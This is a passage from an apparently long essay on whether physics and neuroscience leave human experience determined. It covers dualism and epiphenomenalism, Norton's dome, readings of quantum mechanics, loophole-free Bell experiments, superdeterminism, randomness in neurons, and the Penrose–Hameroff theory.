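| View | What experience is | When the dependence thesis holds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | A physical process | Always |
| Epiphenomenalism | A nonphysical effect of the brain that has no physical effects | If the brain produces experience by strict laws |
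| Interactionist dualism | Something nonphysical that the brain affects and that affects the brain | If the physical state fixes the state of the mind |
| Panpsychism | A basic feature of matter, or something built out of such features | If strict laws tie these features to physical states |

Under any of these views, if the dependence thesis holds and earlier physical states also fix later ones, then experience is determined.

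Earlier physical states can determine later experience even if interactionist dualism is true, though people often assume otherwise. Let p be the physical state and m the state of the mind. The interactionist thinks that the next physical state depends on both, so it is F(p, m). If the physical state fixes the mind's state, then m = E(p), and the next physical state is F(p, E(p)), which depends on p alone. The mind still affects the brain, so closure is false, but the physical state this morning and the laws, including those that connect mind and brain, fix the taste at noon. If the mind's state can instead vary while p stays the same, the physical state no longer fixes what comes next. This is true even if p and m together leave only one possible future, in which case the world as a whole is deterministic although earlier physical states don't determine experience.

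The best-known argument against physicalism concerns zombies. A zombie duplicate of the woman would drink the coffee, make a face and say "this is bitter", but taste nothing. According to the argument, zombies are conceivable, what is conceivable in the relevant way is possible, and if zombies are possible, experience is something over and above the physical facts. *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem* (Chalmers, 2013) defends arguments of this type against critics. Many physicalists reply that conceiving of something does not make it possible. But even if the argument succeeds, the state of the brain may still determine experience, because the actual laws of nature may rule zombies out. Chalmers himself thinks that laws of nature connect brain processes with experiences.

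Epiphenomenalists, who have included Chalmers and Frank Jackson, keep the physical world causally closed by denying that experience has physical effects. *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* (Georgiev, 2023) shows how this can follow from a deterministic physics. If the equations for the brain contain only physical quantities, and experience is a separate product of the brain, then solving the equations gives the same future whether or not the experience occurs. Georgiev objects that natural selection could not have favoured something with no effects. Jackson had already answered this kind of objection. Evolution favoured the polar bear's coat for its warmth, and the coat's weight was a by-product. Similarly, evolution may have favoured a useful brain process that happens to produce experience.

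Brownstein (2025) raises a harder problem in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, which is how information about experience could reach speech or writing if experience has no effect on the physical world. (Both he and Georgiev propose quantum theories of mind.) An epiphenomenalist can reply that a single brain process causes both the bitter taste and the word "bitter". A report of bitterness would then be reliable even though the taste didn't cause it. But that reply assumes a regular link between the brain process and the taste, so an epiphenomenalist cannot also use reports as independent proof that the link is strict.

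### Does closure make consciousness untestable?

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that scientists who study consciousness should give up closure altogether. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers have to store or transmit the result of any experiment, for example on a hard disk, on paper or as sound.
2. The physical state of the storage device fixes the data. Two hard disks magnetized in exactly the same way hold the same data.
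3. A theory of consciousness that respects closure changes nothing in what natural science implies about physical events.
4. Any two such theories therefore agree about the physical state of the storage device, and so about which data can occur.

Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that no experiment can distinguish between theories that respect closure, and that closure is therefore unscientific. If they are right, their conclusion would undermine a great deal of research, because they apply it to all the leading neuroscientific theories of consciousness. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness.

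The argument works for theories that differ only in which experience they assign to a brain process. Suppose two theories agree about every physical event in the woman's brain, but one links the bitter taste to activity in region A and the other to activity in region B. If both regions are active, both theories predict that she will say "bitter", and both predict the same recordings.

But real theories also disagree about what the brain does. Ferrante and colleagues tested two rival theories. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappears, and integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronization at the back of the cortex while the picture is visible. The researchers generally did not find the burst, and they did not find the synchronization. Kleiner and Hartmann concede that experiments can show a theory to be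 wrong about physical events, and this greatly weakens their conclusion. By their definition, a theory respects closure only if a final natural science would confirm every physical event it posits. A theory that predicts a burst that never happens does not meet this condition. So their proof covers only theories whose physical claims are all true, and researchers need experiments to find out which theories those are.

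The proof does point to a real limitation. A missing burst counts against the workspace theory only if the person was conscious of the picture at the relevant time, and researchers infer this from reports or from assumptions about visible pictures. A defender of the theory could always insist that the person experienced nothing. Most scientists would reject this because it treats reports as unreliable for no good reason. Kleiner and Hartmann are right that the stored data alone do not require this judgement of plausibility. But scientists often have to choose between explanations that fit the same data, so "unscientific" is too strong a word for closure.

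Kleiner and Hartmann want theories to specify how consciousness changes physical events, which would make the theories easier to test. Physiologists have not yet found any such changes. Even if they do, experience might still be determined, because the brain's earlier state could fix everything the mind does, including how it acts on the brain.

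## Whether physics is deterministic, and what Bell experiments prove

Even if the state of the brain fixes the experience, the state of the world at six o'clock fixes the taste at noon only if earlier physical states fix later ones. Newton's laws don't determine what happens next in every case, and some versions of quantum mechanics are deterministic. So it is too simple to say, as people often do, that classical physics was deterministic and quantum mechanics then showed the world to be random.

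### Gaps in classical mechanics

Newton's laws usually allow only one future. If the force on a particle changes smoothly from place to place, a standard theorem guarantees that the particle's present position and velocity fix its path. But the theorem doesn't cover some situations, such as three identical point particles that approach one another at angles of 120 degrees and collide at the same instant. According to Hoefer's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may return along their own paths or leave along three other lines, also 120 degrees apart, because both outcomes conserve momentum.

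Newtonian physics also sets no limit on speed. In 1988 Jeff Xia proved that five bodies can fly apart to infinity in a finite time through gravity alone. The laws also work in reverse, so they allow bodies to arrive from infinity in a universe that was empty a moment before, with nothing in its earlier state to determine their arrival.

*The Dome* (Norton, 2008) describes a failure of determinism that needs only one object. A unit mass rests at the top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by 2r^(3/2)/(3g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The slope there is √r/g, so gravity pulls the mass along the surface with a force of g times the slope, or √r. Newton's second law then gives r″ = √r, where r″ is the mass's acceleration along the surface.

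One solution is r = 0 at all times, where the mass stays at the top. For every time T, there is another solution in which the mass rests at the top until T and then slides off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Differentiating this twice gives an acceleration of (t − T)²/12, which equals √r, so the equation holds. The mass can start at any time and slide in any direction, and Newton's laws do not even give probabilities for these possibilities.

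The mass's motion is consistent with Newton's first law. At time T its acceleration is still zero, and at every later moment it has already left the top and gravity is pulling it down the slope. The reverse motion is easier to picture. If someone flicks the mass up the dome at exactly the right speed, it comes to rest at the top after a finite time, and you can't tell from its state there when it arrived. A film of this played backwards shows the mass sitting still and then sliding off at a moment that its state at rest didn't determine.

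Malament (2007), in *Norton's Slippery Slope*, doubts whether the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Its curvature becomes infinite at the top, and the problem would disappear on a smoother surface. The top is also infinitely slippery, meaning that a mass moving there at any speed flies off the surface instead of sliding down it. As a result, two standard ways of analysing the motion give different answers for a mass at rest there. The mass may start to slide if the dome is treated as a ramp, but it stays put if the dome is treated only as a platform, like a golf tee. Malament's answer to whether Newtonian mechanics is deterministic is "It depends", because nobody has a clear enough idea of what counts as a Newtonian system.

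Norton replies that textbooks routinely use surfaces with worse defects than the dome's, such as a table with a perfectly sharp edge. Critics could add a fourth law to exclude the dome, but a law stating only that determinism holds would not identify which possible motion is the right one. Fletcher (2011), in *What Counts as a Newtonian System*, concludes that physicists use many conceptions of classical mechanics and that no single one settles the matter. That seems right, but it is enough to show that Newton's three laws imply determinism only with a further assumption about which forces and surfaces can exist.

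The dome is not evidence about real objects, because under quantum mechanics no mass can be exactly at rest at an exact point. Einstein's theories have also replaced Newton's. Special relativity removes one threat to determinism by ruling out bodies that arrive from infinity in a finite time. General relativity is less favorable to determinism because its equations allow "naked" singularities, places where the theory breaks down and from which anything might emerge. Physicists have no general proof that collapsing stars cannot produce them. Hoefer adds that none of these theories is a final theory of nature, so whether they are deterministic does not settle whether the world is.

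### Three readings of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement. The Born rule converts amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their absolute values. For example, a coffee machine could send a single electron into a device with two exits and add sugar only if the electron leaves by the left one. If the amplitudes are 0.6 for left and 0.8 for right, the coffee has a probability of 0.36 of being sweet and 0.64 of being bitter. Physicists agree on these probabilities but disagree about what happens to the electron.

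**Collapse.** In textbook quantum mechanics, as Allori and Bricmont explain, the wave function follows the deterministic Schrödinger equation between measurements and jumps at random to one of the possible results when someone makes a measurement. The Born rule gives the probability of each result. On this reading, a complete description of the world at six o'clock fixes only the chances of sweet and bitter coffee at noon.

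If radioactive atoms decay by objective chance, the past does not determine when a person listening to a Geiger counter will hear the next click. So if collapse is real, some experiences are not determined, even if every brain is deterministic. But this would not show that ordinary experiences, such as the taste of coffee, are a matter of chance.

The main objection to the textbook version is that it gives measurements their own law without defining what a measurement is, even though measuring devices are made of the same particles as everything else. Some physicists have therefore proposed that wave functions collapse at random times, whether or not anyone is measuring anything. These theories are also indeterministic.

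**Bohm's theory.** Louis de Broglie and later David Bohm developed a theory in which particles always have definite positions. The wave function never collapses. The wave function and the positions of all the particles together determine each particle's velocity. The electron in the coffee machine therefore takes one exit, and its exact starting position determines which one.

The theory recovers the Born rule by assuming that the particles' starting positions follow the distribution given by the square of the wave function. The dynamics preserves this distribution. Measuring devices are made of particles distributed in the same way, so nobody can use them to locate a particle more precisely than this distribution allows. The apparent randomness is noise rather than objective chance, because someone who knew the exact positions could calculate which coffee the woman will get, though no experimenter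 can ever know them.

With these assumptions, Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as the textbook version. But Hoefer reports David Wallace's argument that the theory does not yet offer an alternative to the quantum field theories that physicists use for elementary particles. One extension of Bohm's theory to such field theories, proposed by John Bell, is indeterministic.

In the third reading, **many worlds**, the wave function describes the physical world completely and always follows the Schrödinger equation. The electron takes both exits, the machine both adds sugar and leaves it out, and the world divides into branches. In one branch a woman tastes sweet coffee, and in another a woman with the same past tastes bitter coffee. The theory is deterministic because the state at six o'clock fixes all the branches and their amplitudes.

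Before she drinks, the woman may ask, "Will my coffee taste sweet?" Both later women remember asking this. If both are equally the woman who asked, the question has no single answer. The past fixes that both tastes will occur, but she has no single next experience for it to fix. Under objective chance, by contrast, only one of the tastes would occur.

People could also be counted by their whole histories, in which case there were two women all along, exactly alike until the electron entered the device. The past fixes what each will taste next, but neither can know which of the two she is. Which description is right depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and physics does not settle that. On either description, earlier physical states fix which experiences occur in the world as a whole. If determinism means that each person has exactly one possible next experience, it holds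 only when people are counted by their whole histories.

### Bell's theorem

Hidden variables are unobserved features, such as the particle positions in Bohm's theory, that would fix results which look random. In 1964 John Bell proved that an important class of hidden-variable theories cannot match the predictions of quantum mechanics. The usual test uses a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in ways that depend on what the experimenters measure. One particle goes to each of two laboratories. Each laboratory chooses between two settings, 0 and 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1.

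Suppose each particle carries instructions for both settings. Call the first particle's results x₀ and x₁ and the second's y₀ and y₁. Now consider

x₀y₀ − x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ − y₁) + x₁(y₀ + y₁).

Since y₀ and y₁ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets on the right is 0 and the other is +2 or −2, so the total is always +2 or −2. No experiment can measure all four products on one pair, because each laboratory uses only one setting at a time. But if the choice of settings is independent of the instructions, the experimenters can estimate the average of each product from different pairs. Combining these averages with the same plus and minus signs as the original products gives the CHSH quantity S, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. If the pairs carry such instructions, S must lie between −2 and 2, but quantum mechanics allows it to reach 2√2, or about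 2.83.

S is equivalent to the score in a game. The laboratories win a round if their results differ when the settings are 0 and 1, in that order, or agree when the settings are any of the other three combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, the share of rounds they win is 1/2 + S/8. They can win at most 75% of rounds using particles with instructions, and about 85% using entangled particles.

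If the results depend only on local conditions, random behaviour by the particles is equivalent to choosing a set of instructions at random, and the average of S over such sets cannot exceed 2. So a value of S above 2 is evidence against local chance as much as against local determinism.

*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) separates three assumptions in Bell's argument: parameter independence, outcome independence and measurement independence. Parameter independence means that, given the hidden variables, the probabilities of the results in one laboratory do not depend on the setting in the other. Outcome independence means that they do not depend on the result in the other laboratory either. Together, these two assumptions express locality. Measurement independence means that the settings are statistically unrelated to the hidden variables. The argument also assumes that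 each measurement has a single result, which the many-worlds interpretation denies.

### A loophole-free experiment

For decades, experiments found values of S above 2 but left loopholes. One laboratory might have had time to influence the other, or the detectors might have missed so many particles that the ones they caught were unrepresentative. *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015) describes the first experiment to close both loopholes at once. In 245 trials with electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, S was 2.42 ± 0.20. The p-value was 0.039, so if Bell's assumptions held, a violation at least this large would occur at most about one time in 26.

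Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023), in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, obtained much stronger statistics. They used two superconducting circuits, cooled to about 0.015 degrees above absolute zero and joined by a cold tube 30 metres long. In each trial they entangled the circuits, used a random number generator at each end to choose a setting, and measured both circuits. Each trial took 107.4 nanoseconds from the choice to the result. Light would have needed 109.5 nanoseconds to travel from where one setting was chosen to where the other circuit was measured, so no signal about the choice could have arrived in time.

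The researchers ran 1,048,576 trials and counted all of them. They found S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033. The excess over 2 is small, but with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁸, chance is not a serious explanation. Their statistical method also allowed for the possibility that the circuits retained information from earlier trials.

A larger S is not automatically better evidence. *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) reports S = 2.583 ± 0.002, but the calculation leaves out trials in which a detector registered nothing. The result therefore depends on the remaining trials being a fair sample, an assumption Storz and colleagues did not need.

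### Why determinism survives

Bell experiments rule out local hidden variables if the measurement settings are independent of those variables. They do not rule out determinism, because Bohm's theory is deterministic and predicts the same results. The theory is nonlocal. Each particle's velocity depends on the positions of all the others, so what happens in one laboratory can instantly affect a particle in another, at any distance.

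If the settings are independent, any deterministic theory in which measurements have single results must violate parameter independence to match the Bell experiments. For at least some hidden states, changing the setting in one laboratory would change the result in the other. Outcome independence cannot be what fails, because the hidden variables and the two settings already fix both results, so learning one result cannot change the probability of the other.

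Nobody could use this effect to send a message in Bohm's theory, since that would require controlling particle positions more precisely than anyone can. Still, the effect fits awkwardly with relativity, in which distant events have no absolute order in time. The textbook version of quantum mechanics shares part of this problem. Outcome independence fails in it, because a random result in one laboratory immediately changes the probabilities in the other. Bell experiments are therefore evidence against a local picture of the world, but they don't settle whether chance or hidden influences should replace it.

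### Certified randomness

Ordinary statistical tests cannot prove that a sequence is random, because a deterministic computer program can produce numbers that pass them all. But in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009) showed how to calculate a minimum amount of randomness in a Bell experiment's results from the Bell correlation value S, without knowing how the devices work inside.

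They measured randomness by min-entropy, which depends on how well the best possible guess would do. If the likeliest result has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p. A certain result has 0 bits and a fair coin toss has 1. For one laboratory's result, they proved that each run contains at least

1 − log₂(1 + √(2 − S²/4)) bits.

At S = 2, the square root is 1 and the formula gives 0, as it should, since fixed instructions could have produced the results. At S = 2√2, the square root is 0 and the measurement result is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss.

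The proof assumes that the devices obey quantum theory, that they don't communicate during a run, and that the settings are independent of them. Pironio and colleagues also derived a weaker bound that replaces the first assumption with the no-signalling principle, which forbids the results from carrying faster-than-light messages, even at a hidden level. The minimum is then −log₂(3/2 − S/4) bits. The table shows both minimums for several values of S.

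| S | Best possible guess, assuming quantum theory | Bits per run | Best possible guess, assuming only no-signalling | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2.075 (Storz and colleagues) | 98% | 0.028 | 98% | 0.027 |
| 2.414 (Pironio and colleagues) | 87% | 0.203 | 90% | 0.158 |
| 2.828 (quantum maximum) | 50% | 1 | 79% | 0.335 |

In their experiment, Pironio and colleagues used two ytterbium ions in vacuum chambers about a metre apart. They entangled the ions about once every eight minutes and collected 3,016 runs in a month. At 0.203 bits per run, that would give about 610 bits. They claimed only 42, with 99% confidence, because allowing for sampling error meant subtracting about 0.38 from the measured S, which left a value barely above 2.

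This does not refute determinism. Pironio and colleagues concluded that the world is either inherently random or deterministic with hidden signalling. In Bohm's theory, a being that knew every particle's position could predict all 42 bits, because influences pass between the ions at a level no experimenter can reach. The method does certify that nobody limited to ordinary quantum measurements could have predicted the bits.

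The method also needs some randomness to start with. If the experimenters chose their settings by a procedure that the maker of the devices knew in advance, the maker could load the devices with results that would pass the test. A determinist can similarly argue that if the past fixes both the settings and everything about the devices, a being that knew the whole past could predict every result.

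### Superdeterminism

The assumption that settings are independent allows the settings to have causes. A deterministic computer program could choose them, provided that whatever fixes its output is unrelated to the state of the particles. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, compare this to drawing apples from a heap. If half the apples are red, about half of those in a large, randomly filled box should be red too, whether or not physics is deterministic. Similarly, the particles measured at each setting should be representative of all the particles.

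Superdeterministic theories hold that the pairs measured at one setting differ systematically from those measured at another, even though the experimenters' choices of setting pass every test of randomness. Particles with fixed local instructions could then produce any value of S, because only pairs with suitable instructions would be measured at each setting.

Waegell and McQueen distinguish three ways the particles could match the measurement settings. The universe might have begun in a special state that lined them up billions of years later, the match might be an enormous fluke, or the laws of nature might forbid certain combinations of settings and particles. A fluke could happen in an indeterministic world, so superdeterminism does not require determinism, despite its name.

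Experimenters have tried to make superdeterminism less plausible. Some have used light from distant stars or quasars to choose the measurement settings. In the Big Bell Test of 30 November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers supplied the choices for 13 experiments in 12 laboratories on five continents (*The road of quantum entanglement*, 2026). A superdeterminist would have to say that the volunteers' choices and the particles were correlated all along. But Storz and colleagues point out that no experiment can exclude a common cause altogether, because it could lie arbitrarily far in the past.

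Critics object that such reasoning would make any experiment worthless. If a coin decided who got the drug in a trial, a sceptic could say that the coin always picked patients who were about to recover anyway. Shimony, Horne and Clauser argued in 1976 that scientists must assume there are no such hidden conspiracies if they are to discover laws by experiment.

Superdeterminists answer that the correlation might be confined to quantum experiments and might follow from simple laws. One recent model has fairly simple starting conditions, but it requires infinitely many copies of the universe. Every point in space contains its own internal copy, all the copies start out the same, and each evolves independently according to Bohm's theory. Waegell and McQueen call superdeterminism "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific, since someone may yet develop a proper theory. Bell wrote that he did not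 expect to see a serious theory of this kind.

Evidence against superdeterminism does not rule out determinism, because the past could fix every event without coordinating the measurement settings with the particles. Most deterministic theories, including Bohm's, accept that the settings are independent of the particles.

### The Conway–Kochen theorem

John Conway and Simon Kochen argued for a striking conclusion about particles in *The Free Will Theorem*: if experimenters' choices are not fixed by the past, neither are the responses of certain particles. They later strengthened the result in *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008). Unlike the CHSH argument, the proof does not involve statistics. It uses three axioms:

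1. **SPIN.** When someone measures the squared spin of a certain kind of particle in three perpendicular directions, the results are always two 1s and one 0, in some order.
2. **TWIN.** Two such particles can be entangled so that they always give the same result for the same direction.
3. **MIN.** If the experiments are far enough apart that no light signal can connect them, each experimenter can choose freely, and the choice does not affect the other particle's response.

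Suppose the past fixes the second particle's response to every direction an experimenter might measure. By MIN, these responses cannot depend on what the first experimenter does. By TWIN, the first particle must give the same response in each direction, whichever other two directions the experimenter measures with it. So a single list assigns a 0 or a 1 to every direction, and by SPIN it must contain exactly one 0 for every three perpendicular directions. But Kochen and Ernst Specker had already proved that no such list exists, and 33 directions are enough to produce a contradiction. Therefore, nothing in the particle's past determines its response.

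The proof is valid, but it cannot persuade a determinist who rejects MIN. Someone who believes that the past fixes every event denies that the experimenters' choices are free in the sense the theorem requires. A follower of Bohm denies the other part of MIN, that a distant choice cannot affect the response. *Review of Nelson's analysis of Bell's theorem* (2013) treats Bell's theorem as a close analogue, and determinists can avoid both theorems' conclusions in much the same ways.

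Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, offers a version of the theorem that does not rely on the experimenters' free will, the feature critics found most suspicious. But no theorem can derive indeterminism from the predictions of quantum mechanics alone, because Bohm's theory makes the same predictions and is deterministic. Any such proof also needs a premise that Bohm's theory violates, for example that a particle's response does not depend on how or where anyone measures it.

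### Randomness from imperfect randomness

Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner weakened the assumption about settings in a different way. They allowed the settings to depend partly on the hidden variables, so that someone who knew everything relevant could guess each setting slightly better than by tossing a coin. In 2012 they proved that if this dependence is small enough, measurements on entangled particles can turn imperfectly random bits into almost perfectly random ones. Storz and colleagues note that no purely classical procedure can do this.

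This process, called randomness amplification, makes weak forms of superdeterminism difficult to defend. If the settings depend only slightly on the particles, hidden instructions cannot explain the results, and the no-signalling principle still leads to randomness. A superdeterminist therefore has to posit a strong correlation between the settings and the particles. But amplification, like certification, requires some initial randomness, and there is none relative to the complete past state if that state fixes every setting with certainty.

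### What is proved, and on what conditions

The experiments show that at least one of four assumptions is false. Each of the main options gives up a different one.

| Assumption | Who gives it up | Do earlier physical states fix the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Each measurement has a single result | Many worlds | Yes, all of them together |
| The settings are independent of the hidden variables | Superdeterminism | Yes, in its deterministic versions |
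| A distant setting makes no difference, given the hidden variables | Bohm's theory | Yes |
| A distant result makes no difference, given the hidden variables | Textbook collapse | No |

If the first three assumptions are true, the fourth must be false, so the past does not fix the results. This is the closest physics comes to proving objective chance. The third assumption is the weakest. Experimenters have good evidence that nobody can send messages faster than light, but that is not evidence against hidden influences that nobody can control.

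If all three conditions hold, a person who hears a Geiger counter click has an experience that the past did not fix. To extend this conclusion to experiences that don't involve such a device, someone would have to show that quantum events in the person's neurons or surroundings can change what the person feels.

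## Randomness in neurons and whether it reaches experience

Individual molecules in neurons behave unpredictably. Whether this unpredictability can change an experience, such as the taste of coffee, depends partly on how much of it averages out and how much of it neurons amplify.

A resting neuron is about 0.07 volts more negative inside than outside. If the difference shrinks enough, positively charged sodium ions flow in through pores in the cell's membrane. Their charge opens more pores, which let in more sodium. This chain reaction, called a spike, travels along the neuron's output fibre, or axon, at up to 100 metres per second. Where the axon meets another neuron, at a synapse, the spike can release a chemical transmitter that makes the other neuron more or less likely to spike.

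### From single channels to single spikes

The pores are proteins called ion channels. Surrounding molecules constantly jostle a channel and occasionally knock it from its closed shape to its open one, or back. Researchers who record from one channel at a constant voltage see the current switch on and off at irregular times. In the simplest models, a closed channel has a fixed probability of opening in each instant, and an open channel has a fixed probability of closing. The time a channel stays open then has a standard deviation equal to its average.

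Most of this variation averages out when a spike involves thousands of channels. If each of N independent channels is open half the time, the number open typically differs from its average by a fraction 1/√N, which is 10% for 100 channels and 1% for 10,000. Very thin axons have too few channels for the variation to average out. *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring* (Faisal, White and Laughlin, 2005) reported simulations in which one sodium channel that happens to open can set off a spike without any input if the axon is less than about 0.1 micrometres wide.

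Synapses are much less reliable than thick axons. In a textbook that Balaguer quotes, Peter Dayan and L. F. Abbott write that a spike does not always make a synapse release transmitter, and that a synapse sometimes releases transmitter without a spike. In *An evaluation of causes for unreliability of synaptic transmission*, Allen and Stevens (1994) measured the failures in slices of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. At individual synapses, more than half of the arriving spikes produced no response in the next neuron. Allen and Stevens ruled out that the axon had not fired, that the spike had died out where the axon branched, and that the slices were too cold, and concluded that the release mechanism itself was the main cause.

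Whether such failures matter depends on how close the receiving neuron is to firing. Suppose spikes arrive at a hundred synapses at once, and each synapse releases transmitter with probability 0.3. On average, 30 will release it, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. A neuron that needs 45 releases to fire will almost never fire, and one that needs only 15 will almost always fire. But a neuron that needs 30 will fire about half the time, and a single synapse can then determine whether it fires.

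A neuron can convert its input into spikes very consistently. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of spike timing in neocortical neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. A constant current produced spikes at different times on different trials, but a current that fluctuated like natural input produced spikes at the same times to within less than a millisecond. So noisy ion channels need not make a neuron's output noisy. However, Mainen and Sejnowski supplied the current through an electrode, which bypassed the unreliable synapses. In living brains, as Dayan and Abbott note, the same stimulus produces a different sequence of spikes each time, so neuroscientists usually describe responses statistically.

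### From spikes to experience

A network can average over many neurons, but this helps less if their activity varies together. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons in monkeys while repeating the same visual stimulus. The correlation between the two neurons' spike counts averaged 0.12. If N neurons each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

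σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

Averaging over 100 independent neurons reduces the standard deviation to 10% of a single neuron's. If the correlation between neurons is 0.12, averaging over 100 reduces it only to 36%, and adding more neurons can't bring it below about 35%. This doesn't show that molecular noise survives averaging, because the shared variation may have other causes. Two neurons can vary together because a third sends signals to both, or because the animal's attention wanders.

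Networks can also amplify small events. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, recorded from neurons in the whisker area of the cortex in living rats. They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the fifth step would have about 17 million. Inhibitory neurons prevent this runaway growth, but which neurons fire, and when, can still change. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in either direction, for reasons unrelated to the stimulus.

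Nobody knows whether experience depends on exact patterns of spikes or only on firing rates averaged over many neurons. If it depends on exact patterns, a small event such as a single failed synapse could very quickly change what a person feels. If it depends only on averaged rates, most of the amplified variation may never affect it. The brain would then resemble the four-state example, in which every step was random but red and green always alternated. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex mainly uses firing rates to carry information, because exact spike times are too easy to disrupt.

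Single neurons can affect behaviour. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond to a weak current in the whisker area. They then made one neuron fire a short burst of spikes. On average, this caused a response in about 5% of trials. A molecular event that determined whether such a neuron fired could therefore occasionally determine what a rat did. The experiment does not show that such events affect behaviour naturally, because the researchers triggered the spikes, and a burst is a larger disturbance than one failed synapse. The rats' responses also do not show exactly what they felt.

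### Is the noise objective chance?

A model that gives a channel a 1% probability of opening in the next instant works equally well whether the opening is objectively random or determined by the exact positions and speeds of the surrounding molecules. Neuroscientists cannot measure all those positions and speeds, and they rarely need to.

Balaguer wrote to several neuroscientists about whether neural events are truly random. Dayan replied that people would argue there are good thermal reasons to consider channel opening truly random, leaving aside philosophical debates about hidden variables. Sebastian Seung thought that whether synapses and spikes are truly random is more a question for physics than for neuroscience. Christof Koch said that nobody knew how much of the randomness comes from quantum events that the cell amplifies and how much from classical thermal motion.

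Balaguer's conclusion doesn't depend on the few private replies, which are not a survey of the field. Neuroscientists' models are compatible with chance in the brain, so they give no reason to believe that every neural event is determined. They also give no reason to believe in objective chance.

The two sources Koch mentions may not be separate. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2014) estimates that in water, quantum uncertainty about a molecule's path grows as large as the molecule itself after about one collision. If this is right, the thermal jostling that opens ion channels is already quantum noise. That noise would be objective chance if wave functions collapse at random, but not in Bohm's theory, where the particles' exact positions determine the outcome of every collision.

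### Ellis and Rovelli on the brain

The physicist George Ellis argues in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) that the microscopic state of a brain makes its later activity possible but does not determine it. He defends this view against another physicist, Carlo Rovelli. One of his arguments is that brains are open systems that constantly receive new information, so a brain's state in the morning cannot determine its state at noon.

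Ellis also argues from learning. He accepts that the microscopic state determines what happens next as long as the connections between neurons stay fixed. But learning changes those connections, which limit where ions and electrons can go. He concludes that large-scale facts, such as the rules of a game someone is learning, influence what the particles do. He adds that the random motion of molecules gives living things a range of possibilities, and they select the ones that serve their needs.

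Rovelli replies that every large-scale cause is an arrangement of particles. He imagines two planets where people play chess by slightly different rules. The games go differently, but only because the players have different memories, and therefore physically different synapses. The rules cannot differ without some difference in the particles. Rovelli also includes a person's surroundings in the physical state, which answers the point about open systems.

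The argument from learning fails for a related reason. If laws fix every step, as in the deterministic four-state brain, they also fix the state many steps later, even if the person learns something along the way. Ellis's concession about a single step therefore implies the conclusion he rejects, as long as the state includes the person's surroundings.

Ellis's appeal to randomness is stronger. Rovelli claims only that the initial microscopic state fixes the *probabilities* of later outcomes. If quantum chance is objective and affects synapses, Ellis is right that the earlier state does not determine what the brain does. But then quantum chance defeats determinism, and selection adds nothing to the argument. If hidden causes determine the molecules' motion, whatever the organism selects may be determined as well.

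Ellis objects that statistics cannot explain particular events, such as the words Rovelli chose in an email. That may be true, but if the choice was random, nothing else explains why Rovelli chose one word rather than another.

### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose a more direct link between quantum events and experience. Penrose used Kurt Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal mathematical systems to argue that human understanding cannot be a kind of computation. He looked for a physical process that no computer could reproduce, and suggested that it occurs when wave functions collapse.

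In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a state that combines two or more possibilities, such as being in two places. According to Penrose, a superposition of two arrangements of mass also combines two different shapes of spacetime, and this makes it unstable. It collapses by itself after a time of about

t = ħ/E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with separating the two arrangements. The more mass is involved, the sooner the collapse.

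Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, which can take two shapes. According to this theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, many tubulins enter a superposition of both shapes, and each collapse is a moment of experience.

According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), Penrose and Hameroff originally set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. This requires about 20 billion tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. Later they also considered a collapse time of 10⁻⁷ seconds, which requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one ten-thousandth of the brain's total. The slower rhythms of thought would then come from interference between faster oscillations, much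 as two notes of slightly different pitch produce a slow beat.

### Tegmark's calculation

Superpositions are hard to preserve in a warm, wet brain because of a process called decoherence. When a molecule bounces off an object that is in a superposition of two places, the molecule carries away information about where the object is. The two possibilities then stop interfering with each other, and the object behaves for practical purposes as if it were in one place or the other.

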